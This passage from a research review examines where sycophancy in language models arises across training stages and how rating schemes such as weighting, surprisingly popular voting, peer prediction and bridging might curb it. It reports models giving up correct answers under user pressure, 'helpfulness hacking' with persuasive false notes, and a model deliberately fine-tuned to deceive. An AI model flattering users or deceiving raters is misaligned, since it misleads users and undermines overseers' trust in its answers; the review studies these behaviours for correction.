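A much larger study supports the idea that "base" models differ in what they have already learned about conversation. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) covers 741 checkpoints, most of them from pretraining, across 30 training histories. Huang and Cai gave each checkpoint a short moral account, such as one about putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They then wrote the assistant's verdict themselves and had the user disagree. As a control, they had the user make a neutral remark instead, because models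 often change a verdict without any pressure.

Most of the models tended to change their verdicts when the user disagreed even before post-training began, but this tendency appeared at different points in training. In OLMo 3 7B, the user's disagreement initially raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points. The effect reached 59 points within 2,000 training steps after the developers added text with instructions and responses late in pretraining. K2-Horizon showed the effect from its first published checkpoint. Apertus 8B showed little effect until fine-tuning, when it rose from 10 to 27 points. Between base model and release, the effect typically changed by 11 points, rising in some models and falling in others.

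Huang and Cai supplied the first answer, which was often not the one the checkpoint would have given. This makes it easier for the model to change its answer than in Yao and colleagues' experiment, which tested models on their own correct answers. That may explain part of the difference in how base models behaved in the two studies.

### What preference training adds

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared the training stages of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 on three tests of sycophancy. In all nine combinations of model and test, the fine-tuned checkpoint already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

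The 92% figure understates the importance of preference training in some cases. In the test of agreement with users' opinions, a model with no tendency to agree or disagree would score about 50%. Tülu 3 scored 72.1% as a base model, 84.8% after fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference training. Preference training therefore accounts for 36% of the rise from the base model. Three of the four increases occurred in one model, OLMo 3, whose score rose in every test.

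Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger increase in that model. They used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study could answer, then had the user object in eleven ways that didn't name another answer. OLMo 3 7B gave up a correct answer 12.5% of the time before preference training and 31.6% afterwards. One objection said that most people disagreed with the answer, but these figures are averages across all eleven, so they don't show the effect of that objection alone.

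Results from both studies show how much the choice of test matters for OLMo 3 7B:

| What the test counts | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a right answer under escalating rebuttals | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Validating or sparing the user in advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
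| Dropping a right answer when the user names no other | not tested | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Dropping a right answer when the user names a wrong one | not tested | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |

A researcher who ran only one of these tests could blame almost any stage, depending on the test. Fine-tuning accounts for most of the sycophancy in advice, while agreement with opinions rose most in the final stage of reinforcement learning. Preference training more than doubled how often the model gave in when the user simply objected. It made almost no difference when the user named a wrong answer, because the fine-tuned model already gave in nearly every time.

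The rebuttals in the first row also became more forceful, eventually adding justifications and citations, so a base model that keeps its answer after a bare "are you sure?" may still change it in response to them. Base models' scores are also less reliable than the others, because these models often produced malformed replies that the researchers had to filter out.

### Sycophancy from data that doesn't contain it

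The comparisons used to train OLMo 3 don't appear to reward sycophancy. Only 4% came from conversations with more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact. Blank and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each answer endorsed the user's view. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time. By the reward-gap argument of Shapira and colleagues, such comparisons should have taught the model to correct people. But almost none involved a user objecting to an answer, so the model's behaviour in that situation had to generalise from other comparisons.

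Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the preference pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, without any judgement of the individual answers. After an objection that gave no reason, the larger model gave up correct answers 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. A model trained only on these pairs gave up correct answers more than a third of the time. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

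When the training was repeated with other pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates of giving way explained about three quarters of the variation in the result. Two OLMo 2 models are a good check because the smaller one is more sycophantic. Preferring the smaller model's answers raised the trained model's rate from 12.5% to 17.9%, while preferring the larger model's answers left it at 11.9%.

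Another pair of models doesn't fit. Qwen3-14B gives way slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, yet preferring Qwen3-14B's answers raised the rate to 24.5%, and preferring Qwen3-4B's lowered it to 6.6%. Some other difference between stronger and weaker models' answers, such as the stronger model's closer attention to what the user wants, probably also contributes.

Preference training can raise or lower the rate, depending on where the comparisons come from. Tülu 3's developers had a GPT model judge answers from a varied pool, and preference training reduced Tülu 3's rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 on answers from the same two Qwen models, its rate rose to 27.0%.

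These experiments also weaken an argument in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Yang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training, so the models saw more sycophantic text at that stage. But a model doesn't learn the same amount from a fine-tuning example as from a preference comparison. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 on only the preferred answers, its rate of giving way rose to 21.3%. That increase was less than half of what the full comparisons produced, so much of their effect came from the contrast with the rejected answers.

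### Where a model gives way

A model can become more agreeable on some questions and less agreeable on others without its average changing. Huang and Cai therefore measured how strongly pressure shifted each checkpoint's verdict on each of 240 moral accounts. After adjusting for the verdicts that each model also changed after a neutral remark, they used these measurements to predict on which accounts the released model would yield.

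The base models' results predicted almost nothing about the released models' weak points. For Tülu 3 8B, results from the preference-trained checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while results from another model trained from the same base removed 19%. Hermes 3 and Meta's own version were both trained from Llama 3.1 8B, but in the peanut story, the user's disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 and only from 49% to 60% in Meta's version.

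Payoff bias would produce this kind of pattern, because it increases agreement only on prompts where agreement earns the higher reward. But Huang and Cai didn't measure rewards, and a checkpoint from just before release will resemble the released model whatever the last stages of training taught it. In most of the model families they followed in detail, fine-tuning had already established part of the pattern.

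### Conformity to peers before and after tuning

There is much less evidence about conformity to majorities. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2. Each model answered a question after up to nine other participants had all given the same wrong answer. The tuned version conformed less in every family. The drop was large for Llama 3 and Gemma 2 but small for Mistral and Qwen2, whose base models seldom conformed.

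Post-training appears to make models less conformist but more likely to give in to a user who objects. Much of the drop in conformity could arise because post-training makes models favor their own answers more strongly. In the earlier example, suppose nine participants who say "Philadelphia" push both models toward that answer by 3. That is more than the base model's lead of 1.4 but less than the tuned model's lead of 4.6. Only the base model joins the majority, even though both models give the majority's opinion the same weight.

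Zhu and colleagues show that confidence matters. Models had been surer beforehand of their answers to questions on which they never conformed, and Llama 3 conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate. But the study didn't compare base and tuned models at equal confidence, which is needed to test the explanation. The evidence from individual opinions favours the explanation. Yao and colleagues found that tuned models switched less without being pushed less, and they cite a study by Victor De Marez and colleagues with a similar conclusion about instruction tuning.

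Zhu and colleagues also tested how often Llama 3 8B adopted a wrong belief that the user stated. The base model did so 63% of the time and the tuned model 25%. This result again fits the firmness account and is the opposite of what Gupta and colleagues found in the closely related Llama 3.1.

The comparison between base and tuned versions used only unanimous majorities, so it can't show whether either version has a conformist bias in the strict sense. The newer checkpoint studies don't show this either. A proper test would vary the majority's share at every stage of training and measure the majority force as well as the answers. Counting answers alone could again mislead, because in the majority-force formula a stronger leaning towards one answer lowers the slope at an even split even when the majority force stays the same.

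### Content biases

Models also share some of people's content biases. In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield had an early version of ChatGPT repeatedly summarise stories that psychologists had used to study how people pass on information. Like people, the model tended to keep material that was social, negative, threatening or consistent with gender stereotypes over other details. It also favoured biologically counterintuitive elements, such as creatures that break the rules of nature.

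The experiment used a finished product rather than its base model, so its results don't show which stage produced the preferences. Pretraining is a plausible source, because stories people like to repeat make up more of the text a model learns from. Raters could have strengthened the same preferences if they found such summaries more interesting, but nobody has shown this.

Some evidence suggests that the preference for familiar answers exists before fine-tuning. The base models that Parikh tested already tended to rank the Census's favourite one-word answers first. In OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning didn't make the favourite rank first more often, but it raised the favourite's share of the probability among the leading candidates from 44% to 58%. Fine-tuning similarly strengthened an existing preference in the model's multiple-choice answers.

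### Whose approval these models learned from

The checkpoint studies test preference training more directly than they test human approval. Language models wrote the answers in OLMo 3's comparisons. In roughly half of them, the preferred answer was the one from the larger model, and GPT-4.1 chose the preferred answer in most of the rest. A GPT model also judged Tülu 3's comparisons. Neither dataset therefore depended on human raters who enjoy being agreed with. The experiments on people's reactions to agreeable answers suggest that human raters could make a model more sycophantic than these datasets did.

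Human approval may also have influenced the stages before preference training. Yang and colleagues note that frontier models wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had already gone through preference training. A small open model that imitates their answers could pick up habits that human raters originally rewarded. The researchers would then record the increase in bias at fine-tuning, before the small model had trained on any comparisons. The same influence could enter even earlier, during pretraining, if tuned models wrote or filtered the text, as they did for Qwen2.5.

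As a first check, Yang and colleagues scored a dataset of human preferences by how strongly its text activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy. The dataset scored lower than both the fine-tuning data and the preference data of all three models. But the direction may partly reflect tone. The highest-scoring datasets were full of named characters and cheerful words such as "glad" and "pleased", so an answer written in a flat tone could score low and still endorse a false belief.

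To separate the effect of human approval from the effect of preference training itself, researchers would have to train two copies of one fine-tuned checkpoint on the same pairs of answers, with people choosing the better answer in each pair for one copy and a model choosing it for the other. People would also have to write the fine-tuning examples. If models wrote them, both copies would start with whatever those models had learned from earlier raters.

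## Collecting and combining ratings so that accurate minorities can win

Developers who train on human judgement can choose who rates an answer, what the raters see and how to combine their votes. These choices matter most when the majority is wrong. If 60% of raters think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and 40% know it is Harrisburg, a majority vote picks Philadelphia, and preference training then makes the model give that answer more often. To do better, a developer has to keep raters from making the same errors, or find evidence other than the vote count of which raters know the answer.

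### Raters who didn't write the prompt

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts. If so, the simplest change is to have other people rate those answers.

Suppose a user writes "it's Philadelphia, isn't it?" and the model initially agrees 30% of the time. Suppose also that raters pick the answer that matches their own belief 90% of the time. If users rate their own conversations, the agreeing answer wins 90% of comparisons, and training at β = 2 raises agreement to 97%. If strangers do the rating, the result depends on what they believe:

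| Strangers who believe in Philadelphia | Agreeing answer wins | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 5% |
| 60% | 58% | 45% |

When strangers rate the answers instead of the user, the AI is no longer rewarded for sharing the user's particular mistake, but it is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of raters. Raters who simply like supportive answers will also still favor them.

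Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture directly. The closest evidence is in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to grade how much the answers in three preference datasets (Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment) validated the user's claims. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment mixes the two arrangements, since its 3,603 annotators, from five countries, first rated answers to prompts they were given and then wrote their own prompts (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025).

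| Dataset | Preferred answer validates more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more validating answer won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. The conjecture predicts a difference in this direction, but the datasets also differ in topics, countries and instructions. Chatbot Arena usually compares answers from two different models, so its voters see larger differences between answers.

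Much of the preference was also for agreeing with users who were right. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, it appeared in the preferred answer just 2.3 percentage points more often than in the rejected one in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. The exception was mistaken claims about morality or relationships, where Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

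A proper test would have the person who wrote each prompt and a stranger compare the same two answers. Researchers could run a rougher test on Community Alignment by comparing annotators' choices on prompts they were given with their choices on prompts they wrote themselves.

Other studies suggest that being part of the conversation matters, but they don't settle how much. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say that the AI they chose had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people judged replies in written scenarios, and their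 trust fell once validation became strong. Being part of the conversation may not explain the difference between these results, because the studies also used different replies and measures, and Cheng and colleagues found a preference for endorsement in imagined disputes as well as real ones.

Having different people write the prompts and rate the answers is at least practical. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) took prompts from other people's conversations and had three to five annotators judge each pair of answers independently. Annotators could also mark both answers as invalid, so they didn't have to reward one of two wrong answers. The paper left those pairs out when training reward models.

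### Raters who can't see one another's votes

People who see what others think stop providing independent evidence. Lorenz and colleagues demonstrated this with 144 participants in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). When participants learned one another's estimates, the estimates became more alike, but the group's error didn't shrink. The truth ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, and participants grew more confident without becoming more accurate.

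Suppose the correct figure is 100 and five people guess 40, 60, 70, 90 and 150. Their average is 82. If each person then moves their guess three quarters of the way towards that average, the average stays at 82, but the guesses now range only from 71.5 to 99. An outsider would see a group in close agreement and might well rule out the correct figure.

Votes have the same problem. When raters copy, a large majority can be no more reliable than one person, as with the judges who shared a guidebook.

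Something similar happens on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) found in *The Myopia of Crowds* that voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before. Askers seemed to rely more than voters did on cues such as an answer's position on the page. Part of the effect on voters may come from acceptance making an answer more prominent, but a rating interface can avoid both this prominence and the influence of the asker's verdict by hiding the verdict.

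Seeing other people's estimates can sometimes help. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Discussion that gave some people extra influence tended to help when the first estimates included a few wildly wrong ones, and to hurt when they didn't. A few enormous guesses can badly distort a simple average, and giving one person extra weight, even someone picked at random, usually reduces that distortion. Raters choosing between two answers can't make such extreme errors, so this finding gives developers little reason to show raters each other's votes.

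Hiding votes doesn't guarantee independence either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) is about how sustained strain at work may change what raters reward. If a whole team works the same exhausting shifts, its members' judgements may drift together. A developer who checks quality by measuring how often raters agree would then mistake the shared drift for reliability.

### Weighting raters by accuracy

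A developer can also test raters on questions with known answers and give the accurate ones more weight. If raters judge independently and two answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability q is

weight = ln(q / (1 − q))

The answer with the larger total weight wins. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, while someone who is right 90% of the time gets 2.2, slightly more than the combined weight of five people who are each right 60% of the time.

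Suppose six of ten raters say Philadelphia and four say Harrisburg. If the six each got 55% of the test questions right and the four each got 75%, the total weights are 1.2 for Philadelphia and 4.4 for Harrisburg. The weighting raises Harrisburg's share of the vote from 40% to 78%. After training at β = 4 from an even start, the model would say "Harrisburg" 99% of the time instead of 16%.

This is payoff bias with accuracy as the payoff, and it works only if accuracy on the test predicts accuracy on the question at hand. If the six who say Philadelphia are the ones who did well on the test, the same weights raise the wrong answer's share from 60% to 89%. Short tests are also unreliable, since a rater whose true accuracy is 60% has about a one in eight chance of getting at least 15 of 20 questions right.

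Weighting raters by job title or degree builds prestige bias into the training data, but it can be tempting because many of the answers they compare have no answer key. A professor of geography probably deserves extra weight on state capitals but not on medicine. The reward model isn't given the professor's title and learns only from the professor's preferences, which may include a taste for jargon as well as for accurate answers.

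Another possible sign of knowledge is that a person keeps their estimate after seeing other people's. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes improving the group's estimate by measuring how far each person moves towards others' estimates, on the idea that people who know something have a reason to hold their position. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites earlier work in which selecting resistant people did improve accuracy. However, stubborn people also resist. Both papers deal with estimates and predictions, so whether resistance identifies good raters of chatbot answers is an open question.

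*Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports that incentives can make people conform more and leave the group worse off. A developer who pays raters for accuracy therefore has another reason to keep them from seeing each other's votes.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method for choosing an answer using people's predictions of what others will say. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of people will give each answer. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose actual share is larger than its average predicted share. It doesn't require test questions or a record of past accuracy.

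Suppose everyone understands that 90% of people would name Philadelphia if it were the capital, and that 60% would name it even if it weren't, because it is the famous city. What people don't know for certain is which situation they are in. Starting from even odds, a person whose own information points to Philadelphia should think it 60% likely to be the capital. That person's prediction for the share of "Philadelphia" answers is

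0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%

A person whose information points to Harrisburg should think Philadelphia is only 20% likely to be right and, by the same calculation, predict that 66% of people will answer "Philadelphia". If 60% of people have information pointing to Philadelphia and 40% have information pointing to Harrisburg, the average prediction for "Philadelphia" is 73%. Only 60% give that answer, so it is less popular than predicted. "Harrisburg" wins because 40% choose it, more than the predicted 27%.

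The same reasoning works whichever answer has the majority. Everybody's prediction is a mixture of 60% and 90%, so the average falls between them. The actual share for Philadelphia is 60% if Harrisburg is the capital, which is below the average prediction, but would be 90% if Philadelphia were the capital, which is above it.

According to MIT, choosing the surprisingly popular answer led to 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than votes weighted by confidence, across questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. For every 100 errors majority voting makes, the method still makes about 79.

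Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that the method relies on some evidence being widely known and other evidence being confined to small groups. Nearly everyone knows that Philadelphia is large and historic. People who know that Harrisburg is Pennsylvania's capital know this too, so they can predict that many others will wrongly choose Philadelphia. Seung, quoted by PsyPost, calls the method elitist because it looks for experts, but democratic because anyone could be one. It therefore avoids the prestige bias of weighting answers by credentials.

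The method fails if the people who are right don't realise how unusual they are. If each side expects 90% of others to agree with it, the average prediction for Philadelphia is 58%. The actual figure of 60% is higher, so the method selects Philadelphia as the surprisingly popular answer, even though it is wrong.

It can also promote a fringe belief just because the belief is more common than people expect. If 10% of raters believe a conspiracy theory and raters predicted on average that 5% would, the theory wins. The derivation rules this out by assuming that people know how common an answer would be if it were true and how common it would be if it were false. People very likely don't know this about a conspiracy theory.

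Raters could also cheat. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the original method assumes people don't vote strategically. Anyone who wanted Philadelphia to win could vote for it and predict that almost nobody else would.

Using the method in approval training would mean asking raters, at every comparison, what share of other raters will pick each answer. With two answers, each rater gives one extra number. Rankings would require many more predictions, because four answers have 24 possible orders and five have 120. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) looks for ways to avoid asking for a prediction about every order. *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021) notes that the original method covers two possible truths and some special cases, and that later work by Prelec and McCoy extends it to more. Neither the method nor these extensions help when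 raters compare answers for warmth or style, because there is no hidden fact for their predictions to reveal.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction deals with a different problem, which is that people may not report what they know. It rewards an answer for helping somebody predict what others will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer a question, and another model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is

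ln P(other answer, having read this one) − ln P(other answer)

If reading the answer raises the expert's probability from 25% to 50%, the score is ln 2, or 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the score is −0.92. An answer gains nothing just for being common, because the expert already expected it.

The researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive by fine-tuning it on 50,000 false answers. They then trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and received no correct answers. This training worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. It barely changed an ordinary Llama model, so it seems to have restored honesty rather than added knowledge.

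Peer prediction did especially well when the expert was much weaker than the models it helped to score. Ordinary model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. This makes it useful for developers whose models know more than their raters do.

In theory, honest answering is the most rewarding stable outcome if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for people or models with different starting beliefs, if the pool is large and representative. Their theorems cover one participant who deceives alone but leave collusion largely unsolved. For example, a group could make its answers very easy to predict by agreeing in advance to always give the same code word.

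Raters can also be honest and wrong, as when someone sincerely believes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Peer prediction could discourage careless or deliberately flattering ratings, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most raters make in good faith.

### Bridging between opposing camps

Community Notes is a system on the social network X in which contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. It shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, an approach called bridging. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core:

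predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and the rater intercept allows for generous and harsh raters. The two factors represent viewpoint. Their product is positive when a rater and a note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note intercept is what remains after the formula accounts for viewpoint, and the system uses it as the note's score.

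Suppose 80 raters belong to one camp and 20 to the other, with fitted factors of +1 and −1. Let μ be 0.5 and let everyone be equally generous. Two notes get these ratings:

| | Helpful, larger camp | Helpful, smaller camp | Helpful, everyone | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Broadly liked note | 65% | 55% | 63% | 0.05 | 0.10 |

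The one-sided note wins a majority vote, but the broadly liked note has the higher intercept. More ratings from the larger camp wouldn't change this result, so bridging can also limit the power of a group that rates unusually often.

The result depends on where the fit puts zero on the scale of viewpoints. If zero were the average rater's position, the one-sided note's intercept would be 0.24 and the other note's 0.13, so the majority would decide the outcome again. The algorithm works against this by using viewpoint to explain as much of the ratings as it can, which leaves less for the intercept to explain.

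Both camps can agree on something false. The mistake about Philadelphia has nothing to do with politics, so 60% of each camp might approve of a note that repeats it and only 40% of a note that says Harrisburg. The notes' intercepts would be 0.10 and −0.10, and bridging would choose the wrong one. Bridging would also reject a correct note that one camp refuses to accept, since its ratings would look just like those of the one-sided note in the table. Bridging favours accuracy when partisanship causes the errors and the judgement that the camps share is sound.

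### Training on community feedback

Li and colleagues propose letting language models write notes while only people continue to rate them. They would also train the models on those ratings, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft note, and a program would calculate the note's intercept from those predictions and use it as the reward. Three of the nine researchers work on Community Notes at X. Their paper doesn't test the proposal.

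They warn that a model that maximises predicted helpfulness might learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are false, which they call "helpfulness hacking". The better a model is at research, the more evidence it can assemble for a false claim. To help raters catch errors, they propose having one AI attack a note and another defend it. A model could also settle into a bland style that offends nobody, and they suggest rewarding novelty to prevent this. Helpfulness hacking is the more serious danger, because bridging removes partisan errors but leaves the errors that both camps would miss.

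RLCF is also the name of a method that doesn't use bridging. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name for training on citations, in which a preference model learns to predict which of two papers the research community received better. Citations reflect quality, but also fashion and the standing of whoever wrote the paper. The method doesn't require agreement between rival schools, so it could teach a model to favour popular or prestigious work.

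Written comments may protect against confident errors better than any formula for combining ratings. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) sorts contributors' suggestions by purpose, with separate categories for challenging a note's facts and for criticising its sources. A single well-founded objection can show that a note is wrong even if most raters liked it, but somebody has to check whether the objection is correct.

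### Representing disagreement instead of resolving it

Some researchers want reward models to record disagreement between raters. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) notes that preferences vary widely between annotators, and cites a proposal to replace win-or-loss labels with distributions. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, its label would be 60% instead of "better". This avoids treating a narrow majority as unanimous. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* pursues a similar aim by using annotators from several countries who follow their own opinions instead of a set of rules.

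These methods show who prefers what. In the earlier example of college advice, the developer lacks that information and needs to know that 20% of students strongly need to hear about the Pell Grant. On the capital of Pennsylvania, a perfect distributional model would accurately show that 60% of raters prefer "Philadelphia", but a developer who trains on it at high β would still amplify the mistake. The surprisingly popular method could use the 60% figure, but only together with raters' predictions about one another.

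A distribution of preferences also depends on whose judgements it includes and how much weight each gets. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which calibrates automated raters to such distributions, has language models play raters with different priorities. These include a technical specialist who cares about factual precision and an everyday user whose judgement gets four times the specialist's weight. An automated rater could match the resulting distribution perfectly, and the specialist's view would still count for little because of how the researchers weighted the raters.

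A pluralistic system might then give each user the answer that people like them prefer. That suits questions of taste, but on factual questions it comes close to sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how information about the user affects a model's answers, using invented users and messages designed to elicit agreement with dubious claims. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone other than the user made little difference.

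## Rewarding accuracy instead of immediate approval

Surprisingly popular voting and bridging change how a developer counts raters' verdicts, but the model still earns its reward by pleasing people when they read an answer. A developer can also change the reward itself by subtracting points for agreement, checking answers against a key, rewarding honest reports of confidence, or asking raters to judge answers after they know the outcome. Debate and written principles still use a judge's verdict as the reward but change how the judge reaches it.

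### A penalty for agreement

If training rewards agreement too much, the obvious fix is to subtract something from the reward for agreeing. Shapira and colleagues worked out how much. In their formula for sycophancy, training leaves the rate of agreement unchanged when m₁ and m₀, the average values of e^(βr) for agreeing and correcting answers, are equal. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ), so the right penalty solves m₁e^(−βλ) = m₀:

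λ* = max(0, (1/β) ln(m₁ / m₀))

The penalty is zero if training already favours corrections. If every agreeing answer scores 1.0 and every correcting answer scores 0.6, then m₁/m₀ is e^(0.4β), and the penalty λ* is 0.4 for any β, which cancels the gap between the two scores.

When scores vary within each group, the penalty λ* depends on β. In the earlier example with a few unusually tactful corrections, agreement scored 0.8 points higher than correction on average, but λ* is 0.45 at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 2, because heavier training favors the tactful corrections even without a penalty.

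Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalised model stays closer to what ordinary training would have produced than any other model that agrees no more often than the starting one. The penalty doesn't change the relative odds of two corrections, so the model can still learn to prefer the clearer one.

However, this penalty only stops training from making sycophancy worse, so a model that endorses a mistake 30% of the time before training still does so 30% of the time afterwards. Reducing the rate to 10% at β = 2 would require an additional penalty of about 0.68.

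Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt also takes too much computation at scale, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that keeps the average agreement rate steady. Suppose a model starts at 30% agreement on each of two prompts, with a reward gap of 0.8 on the first and zero on the second. At β = 2, a shared penalty of about 0.47 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 46% on the first prompt and falls to 14% on the second.

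The formula applies only to prompts where the user is wrong, and a developer often doesn't know which those are. Penalising all agreement would also penalise the model for agreeing with a user who correctly says that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. If the model agrees with this user 70% of the time and the two answers otherwise earn equal rewards, a penalty of 0.5 at β = 4 cuts agreement to 24%.

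Detecting agreement is difficult too. Users often imply an opinion without stating it, and a model can endorse a claim by what it leaves out. Training against an imperfect detector rewards any endorsement that the detector misses.

Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tested a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity, then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward. Training the probe only on opinion questions would have taught it to penalise every kind of agreement, so they added film reviews that the user had described as positive or negative. In these examples, an answer counted as sycophantic only if the user and the model were both wrong.

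For the test, a language model wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the researchers kept the comment with the highest reward. They measured how much more often the model praised a poem when the user said they liked it than when the user said they disliked it. As the model wrote more comments to choose from, this difference grew under the original reward but shrank under the penalised reward.

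This shows that the penalty can make feedback depend less on the user's taste, but not that the feedback became more accurate, since the poems had no correct verdict. The researchers also selected among answers instead of training the model, so the model had less opportunity to find wording that fooled the probe. They left the effect on the model's other abilities to later work.

### Staying open to correction

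Teaching a model to resist users can also make it resist good evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of resistance separately in four small open models. They counted how often a model dropped a right answer when the user merely objected and suggested a wrong one, and how often it fixed a wrong answer when given a reference note.

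The worst case was Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking task, where training it to hold its ground cut unjustified switching by 32.9 percentage points but also cut justified corrections by 53.7 points. On questions about obscure people and works, the same method reduced unjustified switching by 41.9 points and increased justified corrections by 9.6 points. Qwen3 8B seldom gave in before the training, which made it give in more often on all four tasks.

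Adding examples in which the model should change its mind helped considerably. On the fact-checking task, Llama's unjustified switching then fell by 26.4 points and its justified corrections rose slightly. But in seven of the 16 combinations of model and task, the model still didn't improve on both measures.

Larger models show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* compared two Claude models on questions where half of the suggested answers were right. Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestions came from a source described as reliable, the models adopted 27% and 98%, respectively. A developer who tested only deference to users would conclude that Opus 5 was much better, and would miss that it also ignored most suggestions from reliable sources.

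Some of this trade-off may come from tests that don't give models enough room to think. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that sycophancy and self-correction rise and fall together when a model can't finish its reasoning. When it can, the two no longer move together, and self-correction becomes the larger effect.

Telling a model not to be sycophantic takes less work than retraining it, but the results are less predictable. In *SWAY* (2026), such an instruction made a Llama model agree with users more, while two Claude models overcorrected and disagreed more than they did without it.

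### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards the model only if its answer passes a program's test, whatever people think of it. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that one developer preferred this method because every training problem had a definite check, so the developer didn't need a reward model whose errors could overwhelm the useful signal.

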